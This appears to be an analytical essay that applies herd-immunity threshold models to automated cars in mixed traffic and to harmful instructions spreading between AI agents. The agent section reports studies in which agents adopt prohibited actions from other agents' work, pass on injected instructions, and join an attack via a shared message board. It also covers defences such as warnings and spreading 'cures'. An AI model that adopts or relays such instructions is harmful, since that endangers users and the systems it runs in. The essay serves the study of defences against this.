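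p > 1 − 1/R0.

With R0 = 3, the threshold is about 67%. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) applies the same formula to COVID-19, with an R0 of about 2.5, and gets 60%.

Vaccines do not always work. If a vaccine works with probability E, vaccinating a share p of the population makes only a share pE immune, so the share who must be vaccinated for herd immunity rises from 1 − 1/R0 to (1 − 1/R0)/E. With R0 = 3 and E = 0.8, that is 83%. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) points out that if E is less than 1 − 1/R0, even vaccinating everybody is not enough. For example, when R0 is 3 and the vaccine works 60% of the time, each case in a fully vaccinated population still causes 1.2 more on average.

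If the immune share is below two thirds, a single case can start an epidemic that reaches a sizeable fraction of the population, however large the population is. Outbreaks die out when the share is above that threshold. This simple model has no hysteresis, so if the immune share dips below two thirds and then recovers, the disease goes back to shrinking.

Safety still changes gradually on both sides of the threshold. In the simplest model of a single outbreak, the fraction z of non-immune people who catch the disease solves z = 1 − e^(−R0(1 − p)z), where p is the immune share of the population. With R0 = 3, z is 94% when nobody is immune, 58% when 50% are, 31% when 60% are, and zero when 67% or more are. Above the threshold, an outbreak that starts with one case reaches 1/(1 − R) people on average, where R = R0(1 − p). That is 10 people when 70% are immune and 2.5 when 80% are. Crossing the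 threshold by a percentage point or two therefore makes little difference, even though large epidemics are impossible above it.

### Direct and indirect protection

If R0 is 3, making half the population immune reduces the share who are infected from 94% to 29%. Direct protection alone would only halve the number of infections, to 47% of the population. The remaining reduction of 18 percentage points is indirect protection, because the half who are not immune also catch the disease less often. On a graph of infections against the immune share, direct protection alone gives a straight line, and the curve with indirect protection included lies below it.

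*Global control of COVID-19* recounts a 1923 experiment that showed this effect in mice. Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a bacterium. About 96.7% died in cages with no immunized mice, and 33.3% died in cages where all were immunized. In cages where a third were immunized, 56.7% died, compared with the 75.6% expected from direct protection alone. In people, vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* infections also reduced disease in age groups too old to have received them, according to Fine and colleagues. In some populations, these groups accounted for between one third and two thirds of the total reduction.

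A vaccine shields others only if it reduces transmission. One that prevents symptoms but leaves people just as infectious protects only the recipients. Some proposed malaria vaccines would instead protect only other people, by blocking the parasite's development in mosquitoes that bite a vaccinated person.

People who rely on indirect protection remain fully susceptible. Fine and colleagues trace outbreaks of measles and mumps among university students to people who had not been vaccinated and had not caught the disease as children because the immunity of others shielded them. An AI agent with no resistance of its own could similarly look safe while its neighbours are resistant, then fail when it moves to a different population.

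### What the formula assumes

The formula's least realistic assumption is that people mix at random. Fine and colleagues imagine a high-risk group in which each case infects five others and a low-risk group in which each case infects one, with no infection between the groups. R0 is then 5, and the formula requires 80% of everyone to be immune. But immunizing 80% of the high-risk group alone would prevent any epidemic. Conversely, a disease can spread within clusters of unvaccinated people even when the overall immune share is above the threshold. Some networks have no sharp threshold. *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes* (2026) notes that protection can instead build up gradually as the immune share rises.

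The formula also assumes that infected people eventually stop infecting others. R0 is the number of infections a person causes over the whole infectious period, so it equals the rate at which they infect others divided by the rate at which they recover, which is how *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* calculates it. If nobody ever stopped spreading the disease, R0 would be infinite and the threshold would be 100%.

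Finally, the formula assumes that an individual's immunity doesn't depend on how many others are immune. But parents have less reason to vaccinate a child when nearly all other children are vaccinated, so uptake can fall when it gets close to the threshold. An agent's resistance could also weaken as more agents become infected, for instance if it tends to follow the majority. Fine and colleagues advise managers of vaccination programmes to aim for 100% coverage rather than a calculated threshold.

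### Cars that absorb other drivers' mistakes

*Herd immunity for traffic safety in mixed automated traffic* (Calvert, van Arem and Lappin, 2022) applies the idea to road traffic. In this analogy, a dangerous event such as sudden braking is the infection, which spreads as each driver has to react to the one in front. Connected automated cars are the vaccinated. A connected car that receives a radio message about a stationary queue can slow down gently before the queue comes into view. The drivers behind it then slow down too, including any who were not paying attention.

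That mechanism is plausible. Calvert and colleagues go further and argue that safety improves much faster once the share of automated cars passes certain "tipping points". They offer two simulations as evidence.

One is an abstract model of 100 vehicles with no road. In each time step, any vehicle has a 10% chance of interacting with any other. The chance of infection is 5% for human-driven cars and, in the most favourable scenario, zero for automated ones. One human-driven car starts out infected. After 100 steps, risk reached 41 vehicles on average when none were automated, 26 when half were, and only the original vehicle when all were. Calvert and colleagues describe this as an exponential decrease that indicates a multiplier effect.

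The figures point against indirect protection. If automated cars protected only themselves, the number of infected cars would fall in a straight line from 41 with no automation to 1 with full automation, reaching 21 when half the cars are automated. Indirect protection should bring the number at that halfway point below 21, but it is 26. If automated cars cannot be infected, as their permanent immunity in the model implies, then all 26 infected cars had human drivers. That is 52% of the 50 human-driven cars, compared with 41% when there were no automated cars. The count may instead include automated cars that risk reached but that did not pass it on. In that case some human drivers may have benefited, but the published totals do not show how many.

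The abstract model also appears to lack recovery. Calvert and colleagues define a recovered state but give no rate at which infected cars enter it. If infected cars spread risk forever, it eventually reaches every human-driven car, whatever the share of automated ones. There is then no critical share, and the totals of 41 and 26 depend on the simulation stopping after 100 steps. Danger on a real road passes, usually within seconds or a minute, so a model with recovery would be more realistic and could have a critical share.

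That would depend on the road. In a single lane, each car endangers only the car behind it, so R0 is at most 1 and the formula gives a threshold of zero. Any share of cars that reliably absorb danger will eventually break the chain. If that share is p, an average of (1 − p)/p other cars are exposed before the danger reaches one that absorbs it. This average falls gradually from nine cars when p is 10% to one when p is 50%.

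In the other simulation, cars drive along a road at up to 35 metres per second (126 km/h). One car stops abruptly for two minutes, and the cars behind must stop in time. Human drivers respond with an extra delay of 1.0 seconds in one version and 1.5 seconds in the other, while automated cars take 0.1 seconds. Calvert and colleagues varied the share of automated cars from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran the simulation 30 times for each combination of share and delay.

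The average time before the first crash barely changed until automated cars made up about 30% of traffic with the shorter delay, or 60% with the longer one, and then it rose quickly. These shares are the paper's tipping points, but the road was not safe at either of them. Every run with a share of up to 50% ended in a crash. Calvert and colleagues also based the trend only on settings in which all 30 runs crashed, so at both tipping points the automated cars had delayed the first crash without preventing one in any run. The tipping points are where the delay starts to grow faster, and nothing in the simulation suggests that traffic moves by itself to a different stable state.

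Even the shape of the curve is weak evidence of herd immunity, because direct protection alone can produce a curve that rises slowly and then shoots up. Suppose each human driver who reaches the queue has the same small chance of crashing, and automated cars never crash but don't make anyone else safer. The average wait for the first crash is then proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of automated cars. The wait is 1.4 times as long at a share of 30% as it is with no automated cars, twice as long at 50% and ten times as long at 90%.

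Calvert and colleagues also report that the closest call among all the human-driven cars in each run became less close as the automated share rose from 50% to 90%. That could be a sign of shielding, but even without shielding, the closest call will tend to be less close when there are fewer human-driven cars.

The simulation assumes that automated cars never malfunction, and it exaggerates human inattention so that crashes happen often enough to measure. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge both points and call their work a proof of concept. They expect malfunctions to raise the tipping points, just as an unreliable vaccine raises the share of people who must be vaccinated. The 30% and 60% figures are a poor basis for deciding how many automated cars a road needs until other simulations or real road data confirm them.

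### Harmful instructions that spread between AI agents

Harmful instructions resemble a disease more closely than dangerous braking does, because an AI agent that accepts them can pass on a working copy. Here, an agent is infected if it has adopted the instructions and may spread them, and resistant if it neither follows them nor passes them on. An agent that refuses to act on a harmful message but still forwards it is like someone whose vaccine prevents symptoms but not transmission.

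*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) expresses R0 for such a population as d × q, where d is the average number of agents to which an infected agent passes its work before it recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the chance that each recipient adopts the harmful behaviour. In the paper's experiments on 20 scenarios, four models took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% of tasks where they had to continue work in which another agent was already misbehaving. Testing a lone agent on normal tasks would therefore reveal almost nothing about q.

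These experiments do not give a value for R0. They measured whether agents carried out the harmful action, not whether they passed it on, and d has to come from observing real deployments. Wu and colleagues also discuss the Hugging Face attack. According to an investigation they cite, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Contagion is one possible explanation, but the agents may also have found the board independently or because they had similar inputs.

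People who recover from a disease are often immune afterwards, but an agent that an operator resets can be infected again. The share of agents that must have built-in resistance to prevent an outbreak is still 1 − 1/R0, but below that share the infection persists instead of dying out. In the simplest model with reinfection, if R0 is 3 and no agent is resistant, the infected share settles at two thirds of the population.

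Passing the threshold does not prevent new outbreaks from starting either. If agents make 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting the harmful behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and the resistance of the other agents then determines how many follow.

The share of agents that must be resistant to prevent an outbreak depends heavily on how many others each agent can reach. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in one benchmark, where attacks affected it 10.7% of the time. If an infected agent reaches ten others that run this model, it infects slightly more than one on average, which is enough for an outbreak. If it reaches twenty, the chance of an outbreak is 85%; otherwise, the infection dies out early by luck. On a forum where every post reaches everyone, even a small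 population of fairly resistant agents could therefore have an outbreak.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured transmission along chains of agents that met in pairs. With the most effective instructions, infected agents converted roughly half of the susceptible agents they met, and this rate stayed fairly steady along the chain. At that rate, each infected agent would need to meet more than about two others for the infection to grow.

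How quickly infected agents recover matters just as much. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an R0 between 21 and 32 if each agent has five active connections and operators clean up 5% of infected agents each interaction cycle. If they cleaned up half, the same equations would give an R0 of about 1.55 to 2.4.

The last column of the table gives 1 − 1/R0 for each of these estimates, assuming that resistance is complete and that agents meet at random.

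| Basis | Conditions | R0 | Resistant share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* | 10.7% infected per contact, 20 contacts | 2.1 | 53% |
| Same infection rate | 100 contacts | 10.7 | 91% |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | About half infected per contact, 4 contacts | 2 | 50% |
| *AgentWorm* | 5% of infected agents cleaned up per cycle | 21–32 | 95–97% |
| Same infection rates | 50% cleaned up per cycle | 1.55–2.4 | 36–58% |

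These shares are projections, not observed thresholds, and they range from about a third to nearly all agents. They differ largely because of assumptions about contacts and clean-up, which vary between deployments, so there is no general answer to how many resistant agents a population needs, even for a single model.

Harmful instructions may also spread less easily on real networks than in the models. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, instructions in ordinary posts failed to take hold. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the harmful ones. The researchers also found several attempts to spread such instructions on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

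In their experiments, a short warning in an agent's standing instructions was enough to make the agent almost completely immune. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome it. Without the warning, resistance varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the standard setting, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a population of highly capable agents is not necessarily resistant.

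Which agents are resistant can matter as much as how many. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading. Agents infected late had no time left to infect others, but even among those infected at least 20 or so steps before the end, 43% infected nobody else, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of the spread. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the most widely read agent in its run. Making the most widely read agents resistant, or screening what they publish, should therefore reduce the spread more than protecting the same number of agents at random, as with the high-risk group in the vaccination example.

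Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, where a small fraction adopted cautious habits that limited how far attacks spread. The researchers observed this caution as it emerged and did not vary the share of cautious agents to find a threshold. In a separate test on six agents, a harmful message reached all of them and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

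### When immunity spreads too

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing the effect of the share of protected agents in *Cowpox*. They simulated 128 agents that chatted in random pairs and protected between 1 and 16 of them. When a protected agent detects harmful content, it creates a harmless replacement that other agents pass on instead. Protecting four agents, about 3% of the population, was enough for more than 95% of infected agents to recover. Without protection, nearly all the agents were infected by the end.

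If those four agents had only been immune, they could have stopped only an infection with an R0 below about 1.03. They achieved far more because the cure spread from agent to agent. In a simplified version of the model, the researchers proved that the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones. This condition does not depend on the share of protected agents, so a very small share can be enough once the cure has begun to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale, when agents that had received the warning sometimes persuaded infected agents to remove the harmful instructions.

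The share of protected agents still affects how much harm occurs before the cure reaches infected agents. As the number of protected agents rose to 16, or an eighth of the population, the peak proportion infected at one time fell from 100% to nearly 40%. With four protected agents, around 90% of the population was infected at some point, although almost all of them recovered. A quick recovery prevents most of the harm if agents do harm only while infected, but it comes too late for that 90% if each agent leaks a password as soon as it is infected.

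## What mixed traffic shows

Few experiments have varied the share of protected AI agents, but traffic engineers have spent years varying the share of automated cars in simulations. They model a road, replace some human drivers with automated cars, count the dangerous moments and repeat with a different share. The results vary widely, mostly because the modellers make different assumptions about how people and automated cars drive. Evidence from real roads is more trustworthy, but it comes from traffic in which nearly all the other drivers are human.

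### How a simulation counts danger

Each car in a traffic simulation follows a formula that sets its acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds. Researchers simulate an automated car instead of a human driver by changing the numbers in the formula, usually to shorten the reaction time and make the speed steadier.

Real crashes are rare, and many driver models are built to avoid them, so researchers mostly count near-collisions, which they call conflicts. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 12 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. This counts as a conflict because it is below 1.5 seconds, the standard cutoff for human drivers.

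Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues (2023), in *Studying traffic safety during the transition period*, simulated an hour of traffic on 20 km of motorway at Granada in Spain. They used the industry's scale of automation, in which a car at Level 1 or 2 assists a human driver, a car at Level 3 drives itself but can hand control back, and a car at Level 4 needs no driver under set conditions. With only human drivers, the simulation produced 3,251 conflicts on average. Compared with that baseline, there were 18.9% fewer conflicts when 5% of the cars were highly automated (Level 3 or 4), although another 20% had Level 1 or 2 systems, and 94.1% fewer when every car was at Level 4.

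Part of the 94.1% comes from how the researchers counted conflicts. They lowered the cutoff to 0.75 seconds when the car behind was highly automated, because they reasoned that it reacts faster. The car with 1.2 seconds to spare therefore counts as a conflict only if a person is driving. The lower cutoff is defensible, but it means replacing all the drivers would remove many conflicts even if no car moved differently. Miqdady and colleagues mention an earlier simulation that used one cutoff for all cars and found that more automation could lead to more conflicts, though its cars also had no radio links.

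The shape of the safety curve depends on which cars count as automated, but neither way of counting shows a threshold. If only highly automated cars count, most of the gain comes early, with 65% fewer conflicts at a share of 25% and 72% fewer at 35%. The same results lie fairly close to a straight line when cars with any automation count, with 18.9% fewer conflicts at a share of 25%, 48.5% at 50%, 65% at 60% and 72.3% at 80%.

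The conflicts in which a human driver was behind make a fairer comparison, because the cutoff for human drivers never changed. From the published tables, the number of these conflicts per human driver fell by about 12% when humans made up 75% of the traffic, by 36% when they made up half, and by 52% when they made up 40%. It hardly changed as the human share fell further. So the simulated human drivers got some indirect protection, of the kind missing from the abstract traffic model in the herd-immunity study.

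Human drivers had fewer conflicts as the share of automated cars grew, but conflicts fell even faster among the automated cars. This is why Miqdady and colleagues report that human drivers were the followers in 8% to 122% more conflicts than their share of traffic would suggest. Human drivers also had 20% to 33% more conflicts behind a highly automated car than behind another human in the same traffic. Their gain therefore seems to have come from calmer traffic overall, not from following an automated car.

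### Why the simulations disagree

Other simulations have produced very different figures from the Granada ones. In the studies that Miqdady and colleagues review, making every vehicle Level 4 reduced conflicts by 90% to 94% on one motorway but by only 8.6% on another. A third study found 30% more conflicts when the share of automated cars was low, and 50% to 80% fewer when it was high.

Sadid and Antoniou (2024), in *A simulation-based impact assessment of autonomous vehicles in urban networks*, trace such contradictions to the assumed driving styles. Some researchers assume that automated cars will leave large gaps and others that they will drive aggressively, and nobody has enough data from real automated cars to tell which assumption is right. In their simulation of Munich, Sadid and Antoniou used an algorithm to search for the best driving style instead of assuming one. Conflicts fell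 by about 25% when all cars were automated, but safety could get worse when only a small share were. They found further gains at almost any share once they accounted for the automated cars' better sensors.

Low shares of automated cars also slowed traffic in a simulation of Munich. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025), travel times rose by around 10% when 20% to 40% of cars were automated. The increase was smaller at higher shares and almost disappeared when all cars were automated.

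Two studies of similar simulated cars can give opposite impressions. *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that when 90% of cars were automated, conflicts fell by 48% at junctions with traffic lights, 81% at a diverging diamond interchange, 98% at roundabouts and 100% at junctions where one road has priority. In *Crash Severity and Rate Evaluation of Conventional Vehicles in Mixed Fleets* (2020), Sinha, Chand and colleagues applied that study's model of automated driving to a motorway and its junctions near Geelong, Australia. They counted only conflicts in which the driver behind was human, because no accepted cutoff existed for automated cars. The number of these conflicts per human driver fell until 60% of the cars were automated and then rose.

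Sinha and colleagues conclude that safety gains are not proportional to the share of automated cars, and that the full benefit comes only at 100%. The second claim is true almost by definition, because with no human drivers left there was nothing to count. They suggest that people cannot adapt to the tight, synchronized driving of automated cars. But their simulated humans followed fixed rules and could not adapt, so the result shows how those rules work when the car in front behaves differently. The rise after 60% is a reason to check whether real drivers have the same trouble, but it is weak evidence that they do, especially as the researchers simulated each share only three times. When simulated cars collided, the difference in their speeds tended to be smaller with 90% automation than with none.

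### Junctions, and the last human driver

Cooperation is harder at junctions than on motorways, because cars must agree on who goes first. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, simulated groups of about eight cars arriving at a junction without traffic lights. They based the human drivers on recordings from Shanghai and made some aggressive, some normal and some conservative. In their negotiation method, the automated cars look for a plan that no driver would gain by abandoning. The cars keep revising their estimate of how selfish each human driver is by comparing the driver's actions with the plan's predictions.

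With this method, cars collided in 1% of trials when 37.5% or 50% of them were automated, and in none at higher shares. This is weak evidence of a threshold at 50%, because the researchers ran 100 trials at each share and 1% is a single trial. If the true collision rate were 1%, there would still be no collisions in 100 trials more than a third of the time.

The six other methods that Fang and colleagues tested show a more convincing jump. With one human driver in a group of eight, so that 87.5% of the cars were automated, each method still had collisions in 1% to 9% of trials. None had any when all the cars were automated. The method with the most collisions at 87.5% assumes that every driver will cooperate. Its collision rate was 9% when 37.5% of the cars were automated, 18% at 62.5%, 9% at 87.5% and zero at 100%. Like a safety contract that assumes everyone else keeps theirs, this method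 is reliable only if there are no exceptions.

On a real road that jump would become a smooth curve, because groups vary. If half of all cars were automated and they arrived at random, only 0.4% of groups of eight would contain no human driver. If 90% were automated, the figure would be 43%. This is the pⁿ curve, which applies because every car in the group has to be automated, and it makes such methods nearly useless until almost all cars are automated.

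With a more realistic model of human drivers, Fang and colleagues also found that five of the seven methods became slower as the automated share rose, the reverse of a common finding. Earlier studies mostly used a simple formula that in effect made human drivers take turns in order of arrival. Fang and colleagues also put two real automated cars, running a company's existing software, at a junction with one human driver. All three braked abruptly and stopped. The human driver then left, and the automated cars stayed stopped until their safety drivers took over. Nobody was hurt, so a study that counted only collisions would classify this as a success.

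*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) simulated a network of 14 junctions with about 7,900 vehicles. In the baseline version, 6.89% of vehicles collided when 20% were automated, and 2.82% when 80% were. Fan also tried five layouts in which automated cars managed some junctions without traffic lights, using driving policies they had learned in simulation. All five had lower collision rates at 80% than at 20%, but in three of them the rate rose at some point in between. In the layout with eight such junctions, it rose from 1.48% at a 20% share to 1.95% at 40%, fell to 0.63% at 60% and rose again to 0.88% at 80%.

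Fan gives no margins of error for these figures, so some of the ups and downs may be noise. The absolute crash rates are also far higher than real ones. In the simulation, one vehicle in fifteen crashes within a run of 1,000 seconds, or under 17 minutes, while real American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once in 250,000 miles. The simulation may still help to rank layouts, but it cannot predict how safe any of them would be.

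| Study | Setting | What it counts | Lower shares | Higher shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miqdady and colleagues | Motorway, Granada | Near-collisions | 18.9% fewer at 5% highly automated | 94.1% fewer at 100% |
| Sadid and Antoniou | City network, Munich | Near-collisions | Possibly more | About 25% fewer at 100% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Motorway and junctions, Geelong | Near-collisions per human driver | Falling up to 60% | Rising after 60% |
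| Fang and colleagues, own method | One junction, about 8 cars | Trials with a collision | 1% at 37.5% and 50% | None from 62.5% |
| Fan, baseline | 14 junctions | Vehicles that collide | 6.89% at 20% | 2.82% at 80% |

In all of these simulations, traffic is safer at the highest share than at the lowest. The simulations differ in how much safer it is, and in whether safety gets worse at any point as the share rises. The share at which safety changes is not consistent across simulations, as one would expect it to be if mixed traffic had a threshold of its own.

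### Cars that need an equipped leader

One mechanism in mixed traffic does give a predictable curve. Adaptive cruise control uses a car's own sensors to keep its distance from the car ahead. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link that transmits the braking and acceleration of the car ahead, so the follower can respond almost at once instead of waiting for its sensors to detect that the gap is closing. If the car ahead has no radio, the follower has to rely on its sensors alone.

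If a share p of cars have the cooperative system and the cars are in random order, it works for p² of all cars, the same curve as for radio warnings between cars. The total safety gain is close to p² only if the radio link provides most of it. If ordinary cruise control gives a benefit a and the cooperative kind a larger benefit c, the average benefit is ap(1 − p) + cp², or ap + (c − a)p². When a is half of c, equipping half of the cars gives 37.5% of the full benefit, compared with 25% on a pure p² curve and 50% on a straight line. The Granada results rise much earlier than a p² curve does. At a share of 5%, p² is only 0.25%, so most of the 18.9% reduction must have come from something other than cooperation between highly automated cars.

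The order of the cars matters as much as their number. If equipped cars travel in platoons of five, four out of every five follow another equipped car, even when such cars are rare overall. When 10% of cars have the system, it then works for 8% of all traffic, compared with 1% if the cars are randomly ordered. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) notes that the benefits depend on how platoons form and how widely cars communicate, as well as on the share. Fitting cheap transmitters to human-driven cars would help too, because the car in front only has to send data.

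Faster reactions can make following another car safer, or they can let cars drive closer together at the same risk. Many studies of cruise control examine the second use because it lets a road carry more traffic. Kumar and colleagues say that early forecasts of large capacity gains assumed instant responses and very short gaps, and that capacity in later field tests was highly sensitive to the gap setting. A forecast may be counting the benefit twice if it assumes that the same fast reactions will make traffic both much safer and much denser.

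### One car in twenty against traffic waves

Some benefits need very few automated cars. On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and further back the traffic stops for no visible reason. These stop-and-go waves travel backwards along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap and slows gently can absorb part of the wave before it reaches the drivers behind. Ciaramaglia, Goatin and Puppo (2025), in *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay*, cite experiments in which evenly spaced automated cars could damp the waves while making up about 5% of traffic.

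A simple model shows why so few automated cars can be enough. Suppose each human driver makes a traffic wave 3% stronger and each automated car halves it. Nineteen human drivers in a row make the wave about 1.75 times as strong, and the automated car behind them reduces it to 0.88 of its original strength, so the wave dies out over time. With 24 human drivers for each automated car, it would slowly grow instead. The threshold in this example is a share of about 4% automated cars, and it works much like the threshold for an epidemic.

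Ciaramaglia and colleagues add that more automated cars may be needed if they are unevenly spaced. When 5% of cars are automated and the order is random, about one in eight gaps between automated cars contains at least 40 human drivers. In the simple model, a wave more than triples in strength as it passes through that many drivers, and it may bring traffic to a standstill before an automated car can absorb it.

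The 5% figure is about smooth traffic, not crashes. Fewer sudden stops should mean fewer rear-end collisions, but these experiments don't show how many fewer.

### Human drivers who take advantage

Everything so far assumes that people drive the same way however many automated cars surround them. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), popular traffic simulators control the other vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded journeys. Neither method captures how people adapt to automated cars. For example, some drivers may learn to push in front of an automated car that always gives way.

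*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), a Penn State study, put 36 people in a driving simulator where 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the other cars were automated and drove defensively. It recorded how often people turned left without yielding and how much distance they kept when changing lanes. As the automated share rose, aggressive drivers became more assertive in both situations, moderate drivers became more assertive when changing lanes, and defensive drivers did not change.

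This small study measured risky choices, not crashes, but it is direct evidence that the share of automated cars can change how the remaining humans drive. The safety curve depends on how strong this effect is. Suppose only human drivers cause crashes, and each driver's risk is proportional to 1 + kp, where p is the automated share. The total number of crashes is then proportional to (1 − p)(1 + kp). If k is 1 or less, every additional automated car reduces the total. If k is 3, the last few human drivers are nearly four times as dangerous as before. In that case, crashes rise by a third by the time a third of cars are automated, and they return to the original level only when two thirds of cars are automated.

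Nothing in *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* suggests an effect as large as k = 3. Its results suggest that aggressive drivers may gain part of the benefit of cautious automated cars, through shorter journeys. An automated car that sometimes does not yield when it has the right of way might discourage this, at some risk to its own passengers.

### Fifty million miles among human drivers

The best field evidence comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the robotaxis' crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. All three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

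Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both figures exclude motorways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

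Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. That is too few to tell whether Waymo was much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

Waymo's cars drove about 0.02% as many miles as human drivers did. The cars are concentrated in certain districts, so they meet one another more often than they would if they were spread evenly. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in 2023 between cars belonging to Cruise, another robotaxi company. But even if the local share were fifty times as high, 99 out of 100 cars around a Waymo would have a human driver.

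Rear-end crashes make it possible to separate an automated car's own driving from that of the people behind it. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, with two crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than they ran into human-driven cars, with 13 crashes, but this difference may be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The pattern is consistent with the rules for safe following distances, since a car controls only the gap in front of it. If Waymos really are hit less often, the likely reasons are smoother braking or quieter roads, because the drivers behind them are ordinary people.

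Some of the overall gap may reflect where and how the cars drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and no one has published how many miles each group drove on such roads. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but about half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so no one can calculate their crash rates. A company with worse results might be less willing to publish them.

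Even so, a 68% difference is large, and it counts heavily against one form of the strong thesis. If "safe" means having fewer crashes than the average human driver, these cars were already safe with almost no other automated cars on the road, so they did not need a minimum share of them.

The evidence is less informative about the share of well-behaved drivers. Waymo's cars were a tiny minority on the road, but most of the people driving around them were careful most of the time. The cars might do much worse in a city where most people drove recklessly.

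A stricter standard would also make other drivers matter more. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the average human driver does not make a car safe, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They judged that the Waymo was not the main cause in 54 of the 64 crashes. Its rate would still have been about 1.1 crashes per million miles without the other ten, compared with 0.2 without the 54. To get far below one crash per million miles, Waymo would have to become better at avoiding other people's mistakes, or those people would have to make fewer. Much of its remaining risk depends on other road users, just as much of the risk to the first airliners with TCAS depended on other aircraft.

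These data cannot show what happens when automated cars are common. At a share of 0.02%, human drivers have had little reason to change their habits, and cars that run the same software seldom have to negotiate with each other. A fault that stops a whole fleet at once is also a much smaller problem when the fleet is a tiny part of the traffic. Extending the 68% to a city where half the cars are automated would assume that none of these differences matter. The simulations that might test this assumption mostly keep human behaviour fixed.

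The data also don't show whether automated cars make other road users safer in general, because the researchers counted only crashes that involved a Waymo. People who would otherwise have been in those crashes do get a limited benefit. At the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 141 crashes with one other vehicle, but they had 51. This reduction is a gain for other drivers only if the robotaxis replaced trips that people would have driven themselves. If the robotaxis put more cars on the road, some or all of the gain disappears.

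A wider effect, such as calmer traffic that prevents crashes between two human drivers, would be too small to detect at this scale. Waymo's cars had about 139 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If they also prevented another 139 crashes among the people around them, that reduction would be well within chance variation, which is about a thousand for the some 900,000 crashes recorded for human drivers in these cities over the period. A better test would compare human drivers' crashes in districts with many robotaxis and districts with few, before and after the robotaxis arrived.

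## Agents trained only with copies of themselves

In most traffic simulations, engineers write the formulas that automated cars follow. A car can also learn to drive by trial and error, but it needs other traffic to practise with. The easiest way to provide that traffic is self-play, in which one policy (the program that turns an agent's observations into actions) controls every vehicle in the simulation. The traffic improves as the policy does, and nobody has to record or model human drivers. But the policy practises only with similar agents, and the first car to use it on a real road will meet almost none.

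Training an agent only with copies of itself matters little in chess or Go. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that no opponent can beat also holds up against strangers. Drivers, however, mostly want to avoid the same collisions, and they often have several equally good ways to do so, each of which works only if other drivers use it too.

### How copies settle on a private convention

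Suppose two cars meet head-on on a road without markings, and each moves to its own left or its own right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and each scores 1; otherwise they collide and each scores 0. The reward is the same whether both go left or both go right.

An agent starts training with random settings, which might make it go left 52% of the time. Its partner is a copy, so going left succeeds 52% of the time and going right 48%. Training makes the agent choose the more successful action more often, say 60% of the time. The copy changes in the same way, so going left now succeeds 60% of the time and its advantage over going right grows. Eventually the agent always goes left and never collides with a copy.

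A second training run might happen to start at 48%. It ends with an agent that always goes right, which also scores perfectly with its copies. The agents from the two runs collide every time they meet.

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, would reveal the problem, while testing each agent with its copies never would. Two runs of this game have an even chance of ending on the same side, so the average cross-play score over many runs is 50%. If driving involved ten independent choices of this kind, two runs would agree on all of them about one time in a thousand.

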